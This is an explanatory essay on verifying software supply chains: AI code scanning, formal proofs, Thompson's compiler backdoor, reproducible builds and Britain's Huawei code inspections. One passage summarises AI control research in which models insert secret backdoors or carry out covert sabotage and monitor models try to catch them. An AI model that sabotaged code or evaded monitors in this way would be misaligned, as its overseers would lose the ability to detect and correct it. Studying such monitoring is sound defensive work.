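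The experiment caused a long ethical dispute. The researchers said they were studying a process rather than people, and the university's ethics board had decided the work was not human-subject research. The maintainers objected that they had been studied without their knowledge and had wasted time on deliberately bad patches. In April 2021 a senior kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, moved to bar contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

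Five patches are too few to decide the matter, but the cleanup provided a larger sample. Kernel developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university, nearly all made in good faith, and found 39 that had passed ordinary review but still needed fixing.

### AI as a reader of source code

Since these experiments, AI has made it much cheaper to read large amounts of code. In 2026 Anthropic reported on a scan of open-source projects in which its model Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious findings and confirmed that 90.6% were real. The false-alarm rate was therefore low, but to show that nothing is hidden in the code, a buyer would need to know what share of the existing flaws the model found, and that can't be worked out from the false-alarm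 rate.

Patch the Planet, an open-source audit programme, found several flaws in vLLM, the program Bayes Impact uses to run its language models. The security firm Trail of Bits lists them in *Issues found*. One of the flaws let certain values disable the cap on the number of video frames.

PHP, the programming language behind most websites, shows how human and AI review can work together. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider without a password run code on a web server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) gives a longer account that begins with a human audit.

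The security firm Quarkslab reviewed PHP's code in 2024. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the audit apparently lasted almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities. While fixing one of them, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit this but found no concrete way to do so. Each possible fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure".

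On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, showed that an attacker could use the problem to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz then reported further attack routes. A person had noticed the problem before these audits, but it was a theoretical worry until the reports showed how dangerous it was and made it the team's top priority.

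The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. A buyer should therefore be careful about treating one AI scan as proof that code is safe. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another flaw that human readers missed for two decades before an AI-assisted search found it.

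When flaws become easier to find, maintainers also have more work. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) likewise says that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, ranking and patching them. Attackers can act before maintainers finish that work. Details of the PHP flaws began to leak a day before the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out.

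These flaws were all accidental. A deliberate backdoor is harder to find, because its author can test it against the same AI reviewers and revise it until they no longer flag it. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to programming problems, some with a backdoor that made them fail on rare inputs. A weaker model scored how suspicious each solution looked, so that people could check the most suspicious ones. This can work with an imperfect reviewer if the backdoored solutions score high enough to be among those people check.

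*SHADE-Arena* (2025), by Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues, tested whether AI models can detect sabotage by AI agents, a broader task than code review. The agents received an ordinary task together with a harmful one to complete in secret, and other models looked for sabotage in a record of what the agents did. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, the best of these monitors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models are much stronger reviewers, but they would also be better at writing a backdoor.

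An AI reviewer could have helped with the XZ backdoor by comparing every release archive with its repository, a dull job that people rarely did. It would have more trouble with the hospital's licence check, because that code works as its programmer intended and only the contract shows that the control is undisclosed.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A review by a person or a model can overlook things, but formal verification can rule out certain faults completely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

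The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Ordinary fuzzing tries only some inputs, whereas the proofs cover all inputs up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For each of 239 test programs, the theorem is roughly this:

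```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    test_program(x) exits normally
```

"Exits normally" means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). The theorem is about a binary for RISC-V, a type of processor, not the source code. It assumes a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of how Linux behaves, and a program that does one thing at a time. Claude patched some of the libraries first, and for those the proof applies to the patched version.

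A program called Rocq checks each step of Claude's proofs and rejects a proof if any step does not follow, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a model "hallucinates", since the checker is small and itself verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines, which is too long for people to check themselves. People do have to read the theorem and the model of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the point holds for any proof.

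Within that scope, the proof gives a stronger guarantee than any code review can. Code covered by a theorem has no memory error, planted or accidental, that an outsider could use to take over the machine. Because the proof is about the binary, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

However, the hospital probably runs its software on x86 processors, the usual type in servers, not on RISC-V. Its AI platform would also run many tasks at once, so it would use the libraries differently from a test program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program of a common x86 type from start to finish. The gap between proved programs and those in use is therefore likely to shrink.

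### Why "no memory error" does not mean "no hidden command"

A kill switch can work without containing any error. The hospital's licence check, for example, can stop the service without misusing memory. A program that shuts down cleanly on an outsider's command has "exited normally", so a working kill switch can satisfy the theorem.

The first version of the XZ backdoor caused memory errors that Valgrind reported, and the attacker then changed the code to remove them. A requirement to prove memory safety would have pushed the attacker to make the same kind of change. The altered build script also added the backdoor only when someone was building a package for certain distributions, so a proof about an ordinary test build would have been correct, but only for a binary without the backdoor.

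Proofs can establish more than the absence of crashes. The blog kirancodes.me describes how ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, another compression library. A natural theorem for such a library is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That theorem could also have held for the backdoored XZ, which still compressed and decompressed files correctly while interfering with logins.

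To exclude a hidden command, the theorem has to be about outside influence. For the hospital's assistant, it might look like this:

```
for every question q and any two outside messages m1, m2:
    answer(q, m1) = answer(q, m2)
```

Computer scientists call it noninterference when nothing an outsider sends can change the answer a doctor gets. Enyedi notes that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 10,000 lines of C, has a machine-checked proof of a property of this kind, so such proofs are possible for real software.

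A commercial AI platform would fail this test even if its vendor were honest, because replies from the licence server and updates are supposed to change what it does. The specification would have to list these exceptions, and a hidden control could use one of them. For example, if the specification lets the assistant stop when the licence server reports that the contract has expired, a vendor could stop it by sending a false report. The assistant would still meet the specification, and the proof would remain valid. AI can do much of the proving, but the hospital still has to decide which outside influences it will accept.

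The theorem would also not cover the version of the licence check that is trained into the model's weights. That version responds to the current date, which the hospital's own server supplies, so it needs no outside message.

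## Debian's reproducible builds and the compiler that hides its own backdoor

Reading source code shows what a program does only if the compiler translates it faithfully. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in no source code, not even the compiler's own.

Volunteers at Debian, a Linux distribution that runs on many servers, have worked for more than a decade to let outsiders check that its binaries come from the published source. Their method catches many kinds of tampering, but catching Thompson's attack requires further measures.

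### How a compiler passes on a backdoor

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. The C compiler, for example, is written in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. Thompson began with a harmless example of what the older version can pass on to the new one.

In C, `\n` stands for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't support `\v`, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary supports `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. After that, the source defines `\v` only as `\v`. The number 11 exists only in the binary, and each later compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

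A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler worked roughly like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a secret password to it
    if source is the compiler:
        add both of these checks to it
    translate source as usual
```

The attacker compiles this source once with an honest compiler, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both checks from the source. Any reviewer will now find the source clean. But whenever someone compiles it with the installed binary, the second check inserts both checks into the new compiler. The login program keeps accepting the secret password, although its source never contained it.

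The second check has to insert a copy of itself. A program can do this if it contains a description of its own text and uses the description twice, once to write out the text and once to write out the description.

Recompiling everything from reviewed source does not remove the backdoor, because the infected compiler does the recompiling. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that an assembler or a processor's built-in microcode could contain the same kind of backdoor, which would be harder to detect there.

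Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force report whose title he couldn't recall. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described it in 1974 after examining the Multics operating system. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes that cites posts on the forum Hacker News, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. Like the XZ backdoor, it was discovered through a side effect, when someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself.

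### Comparing independent builds

To let outsiders check a reproducible build, the distributor publishes the source and records the exact version of every tool, which Debian does in a ".buildinfo" file. Other people recreate that environment on their own machines and build the program separately. Each then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compares it with the hash of the binary Debian distributes.

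Most mismatches have ordinary causes. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the slides for a talk in Hamburg, lists "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps" first, because many build tools write the current date into their output. Build paths, the names of the folders where the build took place, come next. Random numbers and the order in which a disk lists its files can also change the result. A monthly report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across distributions, adds a font editor whose output varies with the time zone.

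Developers have to remove these differences one at a time, and Levsen counts 4,347 related bugs fixed in Debian. The work is necessary because a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause is a backdoor or something harmless, such as a date. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) point out in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that a one-bit difference can be enough for an attack, so a checker can't ignore small differences.

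Suppose the hospital with the AI assistant is about to install a new version of its SSH server from Debian. Debian's build machine produced the binary, and three groups in different countries have rebuilt it. The hospital installs the update only if its download matches all three rebuilds.

| What the attacker controls | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|
| Debian's build machine | Three mismatches |
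| The build machine and one rebuilder | Two mismatches |
| The build machine and all three rebuilders | Three matches, with a backdoor |
| The source code | Three matches, with a backdoor |
| A compiler binary that everyone uses | Three matches, with a backdoor |
| The hospital's checking program | Whatever the attacker chooses |

If the hospital accepted two matches out of three, the attacker would need to control only the build machine and two rebuilders. Requiring all three to match is safer, but then any one rebuilder could delay a security fix by publishing a wrong hash or going offline.

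The rebuilders also have to be independent of one another. If all three rent servers from the same company, an attacker may be able to compromise them all by breaking into that company. Several of Debian's rebuilders run the same program, rebuilderd, so a flaw in it could affect them all. Levsen, who helps run Debian's main rebuilding service, asks more people to set up their own: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" The slides also list, as future work, sharing the results through transparency logs, which are public append-only records in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions.

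Comparing a rebuilt binary with Debian's does not detect Thompson's attack. To get a match, each rebuilder installs the compiler version that Debian used, normally as a binary that Debian built. If that compiler adds a backdoor, it adds the same one on every machine, so the binaries still match.

### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out how to test a compiler for Thompson's backdoor. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different history. Comparing the output of the two compilers directly would be useless, since two honest compilers normally turn the same source into different binaries. Wheeler therefore compiles twice:

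```
stage1 = compile(source of the parent, using the second compiler)
stage2 = compile(source of the suspect, using stage1)
is stage2 identical to the suspect compiler?
```

The "parent" is the compiler that supposedly built the suspect one. The two often have the same source code, because developers like to compile a new compiler with itself.

Stage 1 and the parent's binary come from the same source, so they should turn any given input into the same output, even though they differ as files because different compilers produced them. In the second stage, stage 1 compiles the suspect's source, and the result should therefore be identical, bit for bit, to the suspect binary. If the suspect contains Thompson's two checks, the comparison fails, because the second compiler never put them into stage 1 and the result lacks them.

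Wheeler gives a formal proof that if the two binaries match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. It rests on these assumptions:

- The second compiler, the machines and the comparison program contain nothing that alters the result of this test.
- The second compiler interprets the parent's source as that source requires, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The tester has the right source code and the right suspect binary.

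The second compiler can contain a backdoor, provided that the backdoor does nothing when the compiler compiles this source. It can also be slow or lack features, so a tester could use a simple compiler that is easy to check. Wheeler suggests that the tester could also keep the compiler secret, so that an attacker would find it very hard to prepare for.

Another of Wheeler's proofs shows that an honest compiler passes the test under normal conditions, including that it always gives the same output for the same input. If the binaries differ, at least one assumption is wrong. The cause could be an attack or a missing record of the original build. Wheeler recommends first repeating that build with the original tools, and found that even this often fails. A compromised compiler can pass this preliminary test, so the second compiler is still needed.

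Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the method detected. The largest was GCC, the compiler that builds most Linux software. Many early attempts on GCC failed for reasons unrelated to any attack, so the test takes considerable work. The method makes Thompson's attack much harder because the attacker has to compromise two unrelated compilers, or more if the tester repeats the test with others.

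### Growing a compiler from 357 bytes

Wheeler's method checks an existing compiler. Developers of bootstrappable builds try to avoid relying on one by starting from a binary small enough for a person to check every byte.

GNU Guix, another distribution, has worked this way since 2023. Its chain of builds starts with a 357-byte program that only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The developers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, which builds a simple assembler, which builds a minimal C compiler. Further steps lead through GNU Mes, a small compiler and interpreter made for this purpose, to old versions of GCC and finally to a modern one. Each step uses human-readable source code and tools built in earlier steps, so the chain doesn't depend on a large compiler binary that could contain Thompson's backdoor.

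In exchange, the reader has to review unusual source code. Reproducible Builds (2025) quotes the GNU developer Janneke Nieuwenhuizen as saying that the path through Mes "uses ancient softwares" such as GCC 2.95.3 and version 2.2.5 of the C library glibc, both more than twenty years old. Guix also still needs an existing Linux kernel and a ready-made interpreter to run the steps. This process leaves much less room for a hidden control path than a compiler of many megabytes would, but Thompson's warning about microcode still applies, because nobody outside the manufacturer can read the processor's microcode.

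### How much of Debian matches

Debian has asked for reproducible packages since 2017 but did not enforce this until May 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks a new package from entering the next release if the rebuilding service cannot reproduce it, and also blocks a package that used to be reproducible but no longer is.

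In a follow-up message, Gevers said maintainers could ask for exceptions. Packages that were already unreproducible may also stay for now. Levsen would like Debian to consider allowing no unreproducible packages in the release after next.

The service tries to rebuild the binaries that Debian distributes. For amd64, the usual type of server processor, Levsen's slides report that 97.2% match in the coming release, forky, and 95.6% in the current stable release, trixie. Only 82.7% match for trixie's security updates, although that figure reflects just 15 failing source packages. A hospital would want to install security updates without delay, so it might not want to require a match for them.

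Debian also has an older test, which varies the conditions of a build to find what could break it. An undated overview by Reproducible Builds shows 95.4% of forky's packages passing that test. People disagree about which test is harder. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) calls rebuilding the distributed files the stricter test, while Gevers notes that some people call that rebuild test "easy". Gevers thinks it is the test that matters to users, because it concerns the files they install.

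A high match rate can include packages whose source code nobody outside the manufacturer has seen. The service also covers the closed firmware that Debian redistributes, and these packages can match perfectly because building them largely means copying a file that the manufacturer compiled.

A build that once matched can also be hard to reproduce years later. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, builds apps from source and tests whether they are reproducible when it publishes them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They could build 83%, and 94% of those still matched, or about 78% overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A regulator who wants to check an old version of an AI platform after an incident would therefore need an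 archive of its dependencies and tools as well as its source.

### How many people compare

Few people rebuild packages to check them. Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi also write that "only very few independent verifiers exist". Nobody seems to have counted the ordinary users who rebuild a package and compare the result, but the number is probably tiny, because a large program can take hours to compile.

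Users can benefit from other people's rebuilds, though. Debian offers a program, debian-repro-status, that reports how many of the packages on a machine are reproducible. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 were not. The hospital's engineers could run it in a minute, but they would have to trust whoever did the rebuilding.

In 2025 Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew of no package manager or app store that used rebuild results to warn users or block a download. Under its new rule, Debian uses these results to decide what enters a release. That protects every user of the release, but it does not make the hospital's own server compare hashes before it installs an update.

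SUSE, another Linux distributor, has made reproducible builds an official goal for its enterprise version, as the Reproducible Builds project reported in July 2025. *Lila* (2026) presents a decentralised system for monitoring reproducibility in the type of package manager that Guix and NixOS use.

### Would rebuilding have caught XZ?

Rebuilding the package would almost certainly not have exposed the XZ backdoor. A Debian rebuilder starts from the same source package as Debian, which in this case contained the altered release archive. Every rebuilder would therefore have extracted the same hidden code, added it to the library and published a hash that matched Debian's. Wheeler's method and Guix's tiny seed would not have helped either, because the compiler had not been tampered with.

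Someone could instead have compared a build of the library from the release archive with one from the repository, which lacked the altered script. The extra code in the first build might have exposed the backdoor. But the archive and repository normally differ anyway, so an auditor needs a way to tell suspicious differences from harmless ones.

Li, Jiang and colleagues built a tool for this, VCAligner, which Reproducible Builds describes in its July 2026 report. It compares file contents, instead of trusting the version label, to find the point in a project's history that a release came from. They tested it on 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels seemed to work for 85% of them, but the rest would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million recorded changes to check. VCAligner cut this to under 65,000. It also separates files that exist only in the release from files that someone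 changed. XZ's altered script existed only in the release, but so do many harmless files that tools generate, and a person would still have had to read and understand the script. A more careful attacker could have put the build script in the repository too, so that it matched the release.

Rebuilding can still help after someone discovers an attack like XZ. If a build machine had been running the backdoored library, its owners could rebuild its other packages on a clean machine and compare the hashes to check whether an intruder had tampered with the originals.

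Reproducible builds are much better suited to detecting the SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its Orion product. An independent build from the clean source would have produced a different binary from the one SolarWinds shipped. But Orion was closed source, so only SolarWinds could have made that comparison. Wheeler suggests in his dissertation that closed vendors could give their source and build details to a third party that both they and their customers trust. Britain tried something similar with Huawei.

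### The AI stack

Most of the Python software in an AI platform comes from PyPI, a public registry, in ready-to-install packages called wheels. Cannon explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026) that a wheel does not record which source code it came from. It can list the tools that built it, but nothing fills in that list automatically. Anyone trying to rebuild a wheel therefore often has to guess both the source code and the tools.

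In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and two colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They started with 12,180 releases of popular packages and excluded those with compiled parts, which left 10,449 written purely in Python. They ran two automatic rebuilding tools on these, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. Two of the four researchers work for Oracle.

| | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
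| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Built successfully | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to the published wheel | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Identical, as a share of successful builds | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Identical, as a share of all attempts | 10.5% | 10.8% |

Each tool therefore reproduced only about one release in ten. Both tools could build version 1.5.2 of a testing library called freezegun, but macaron guessed wrong about which code to use. It relied on a signed record of the build, which pointed to the code just before the developers raised the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1. Both tools also had trouble with LiteLLM, which developers use to send requests to many different language models. Oss-rebuild failed to build version 1.83.13, and macaron failed on a preliminary version of 1.84.0.

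These rates are much worse than Debian's, but most of the differences are harmless. A wheel contains a file that names the tool that built it, so using a newer version of the tool can change the hash. Dietrich and White's program, daleq4py, ignores differences like these. It accepted 60.2% of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent, counting only rebuilds that demonstrably started from the right source. However, the user has to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless, which isn't necessary when comparing two hashes.

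A pure Python wheel contains readable source, so a reviewer can also do a simpler check by comparing its files with those in the repository. When Dietrich and White did this, ignoring comments and layout, the files matched for 83.9% of the releases that macaron had built and 93.8% of those that oss-rebuild had built.

These figures leave out the software that matters most to the hospital. Dietrich and White excluded 317 packages because they contain compiled code, which neither tool builds. PyTorch and vLLM also contain compiled code, written in C++ and in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and a rebuilder would need exactly the right compilers to reproduce it. No one seems to have published a reproducibility rate for either package.

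Nvidia supplies its CUDA compiler and the CUDA libraries that do much of the arithmetic only as binaries, so nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild them. Wheeler's test needs the source of the suspect compiler, so outsiders cannot apply it here, and Guix's method cannot produce a compiler whose source is secret. Debian's high reproducibility rates do not cover these files either, because its rebuilding service leaves out the "non-free" section, where Debian keeps the CUDA toolkit.

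The hospital could compile vLLM and the open parts of PyTorch itself. It would then no longer depend on those projects' build machines, even if its binaries didn't match the published ones bit for bit. But it would still use Nvidia's closed compiler and libraries.

Attackers have already targeted packages like these. In one attack, they took over the automated build process for Ultralytics, a widely used image-analysis package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the wheels on PyPI. An independent rebuild from the project's source would not have contained the miner. In another attack, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI called torchtriton, the name of a package that test versions of PyTorch normally obtained from PyTorch's own server. Some users' installers took the malicious package instead. Rebuilding the genuine package would not have prevented this unless the installer also compared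 hashes.

Cannon proposes that build tools record the source and software they used, which would spare package authors extra work. Companies that already rebuild packages for themselves could then report their successes to PyPI, showing users that a named party had reproduced a file. Installers could prefer such files. Cannon wants this to remain optional, so a buyer of an AI platform would still have to ask for it in the contract.

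None of this applies to the language model's weights, which come from training rather than compiling. Repeating a training run exactly is a separate problem.

### The limit of a match

A matching binary came from the published source, but that source can still be malicious. Wheeler makes this point about diverse double-compiling. Levsen makes it about reproducible builds in general, saying that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

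If the vendor of the hospital's assistant left the three-line licence check in its public source, everyone who rebuilt the software would get a binary with the same hash, and that binary would contain the check. The matching hashes would confirm only that the hospital's server runs the code its reviewers read, and those reviewers could still have missed the check.

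## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

A vendor can show its source code to a government without making it public. Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for phone and broadband networks, began doing this in Britain in 2010. At the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, staff with British security clearance searched the company's code for weaknesses. An Oversight Board published seven annual reports on their work, and few other inspections of a closed product are publicly documented in such detail.

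### Who ran the centre and what its staff saw

Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). But the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. The managing director in 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later took over supervising the centre and chose which products it examined. The centre had about 40 employees, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

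The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014, after a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and network operators. The members approved the reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives agreed to the criticism in them. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. It found no major concerns, but its audit did not cover the quality of the technical work.

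The centre's staff could read source code, question Huawei's engineers and test equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. Huawei had 30 days to supply any source code the staff requested and 12 weeks for hardware, but it sometimes missed these deadlines.

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it made an exception and delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that Britain could deal with the danger first. The delay made sense for Britain, but customers in other countries had less reason to welcome it, because GCHQ also spies on foreign networks.

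### Matching the source to the binaries

The centre's reviews were of limited use unless the equipment in British networks ran the code that its staff had read. The Board called this "binary equivalence". The centre had to build a binary from the source it held and show that it was equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. The two did not have to match bit for bit, as they would in a reproducible build, but Huawei had to be able to explain any differences easily.

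The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it, and the Board wrote that the full code "appears to have been provided since 2017". The centre therefore seems to have worked with an incomplete copy for about six years, although a government review in 2013 had called it the best way to keep "complete access" to Huawei's products and code. An inspector who depends on the vendor for the source code may not notice that some of it is missing.

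Even with the full source code, the Board could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. Its *Annual Report 2019* describes the problems found in a trial of four products that Huawei supplied in 2018. The machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source, and the centre could not recreate many of the build environments. One broadband product got a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. The Board concluded that binary equivalence was impractical "at any useful scale".

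By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project for Britain instead of repairing its normal build process. The centre also had to repeat much of its work because Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, each of which needed its own analysis. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

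Debian's rebuilders can start from public source code and a public list of tools. A regulator inspecting closed-source software has to get both from the vendor, so a disorganised vendor can block the check as effectively as a dishonest one.

### Several hundred flaws in a year

In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that an outsider could reach through a public connection. The number rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise partly to the centre's better methods and partly to some badly written components.

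Huawei also struggled to track its dependencies. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station and counted copies of OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts network traffic.

| OpenSSL in the base station's software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70 | 6 |
| Different releases among the full copies | 4 | 2 |
| Partial copies | 304 | 17 |

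When OpenSSL's developers fix a flaw, the vendor has to update every copy, and any copy it misses stays vulnerable. The later version of Huawei's software was much tidier but still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Some of the code would also have misled a reviewer. The C function `memcpy` copies data without checking whether it fits in the destination, which is a common cause of memory errors. Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safer versions that take the size of the destination and check it. The centre found definitions like this one:

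```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count)
        memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

The definition of `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` discards the size limit `destMax` and calls the unsafe function. A reviewer who saw the name in the program would assume that it checked the size, and the definition could be in another file. The Board wrote that such definitions made an auditor's job "exceptionally hard" and that some developers might be trying to hide bad practice.

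In 2019 the centre also found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. When Huawei fixed them, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. Someone looking for a backdoor might well think they had found one. The code alone could show what the command did, but not why somebody had added it. The NCSC believed that the command came from Huawei's poor process for fixing flaws, and the Board said it showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

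### What "limited assurance" meant

In its first report and the *2016 Annual Report*, the Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". But the Board's report for 2017–18 offered "only limited assurance", a conclusion it repeated in 2019 and 2020. The *Annual Report 2021* praised Huawei for fixing particular problems but found "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software.

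The Board meant that it could not be sure operators could manage the risks over the long term, given how Huawei developed its software. It was not saying that British networks had become less safe. The NCSC took the discoveries as a sign that the inspections were working. It said it could give limited assurance only because the centre had made the defects "fairly well understood" in Britain.

The Board never concluded either that Huawei had planted a backdoor or that there were no backdoors. It blamed the defects on poor engineering and reported that the NCSC did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. The NCSC's statement concerned only the defects that the centre had found, so it does not cover anything the centre missed.

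Poor engineering also made it hard to rule out a hidden control path, because a deliberate flaw would be easy to hide among several hundred accidental ones. The Board warned that an attacker who knew of the flaws and could reach the equipment might stop a network from operating correctly. An outsider could therefore get much of the effect of a kill switch without anyone having built one. The Board added that most British operators designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach such equipment. In 2020 it reported that, as far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited these flaws in Britain.

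Huawei (2019) went further in its reply to the 2019 report, claiming the Board had confirmed that backdoors in its technology "do not exist". Its claim to be unusually open was better supported. It had accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, though the Board was still waiting for a credible plan in 2020. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* quotes its call for "all vendors to be evaluated against an equally robust benchmark". This was a fair request, since Britain has not published a comparable inspection of Huawei's rivals Ericsson and Nokia. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports whether Huawei's code was worse than theirs.

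### From inspection to removal

In January 2020 the British government decided to let operators keep using Huawei equipment within limits. It excluded the company from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the access network, which connects phones and homes, at 35%. One condition was that the centre continue its work.

The government reversed this decision within six months. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from using American technology to make chips. According to the Board's 2021 report, the NCSC was concerned that this would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance for some products. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the centre expected that analysing the new hardware would take much more effort. In July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their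 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The immediate cause was therefore a change in the supply of chips, not something the centre had found in the source code. But in *The Security of 5G* (2020), the House of Commons Defence Committee cited the centre's reports of low-quality products when it said Huawei's status as a high-risk vendor was justified.

American sanctions also made it difficult for the centre to obtain testing tools, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the sanctions list. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

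The Board appears not to have published a report since June 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a Telegraph claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve publication. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, work continued at Banbury, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. The public therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence.

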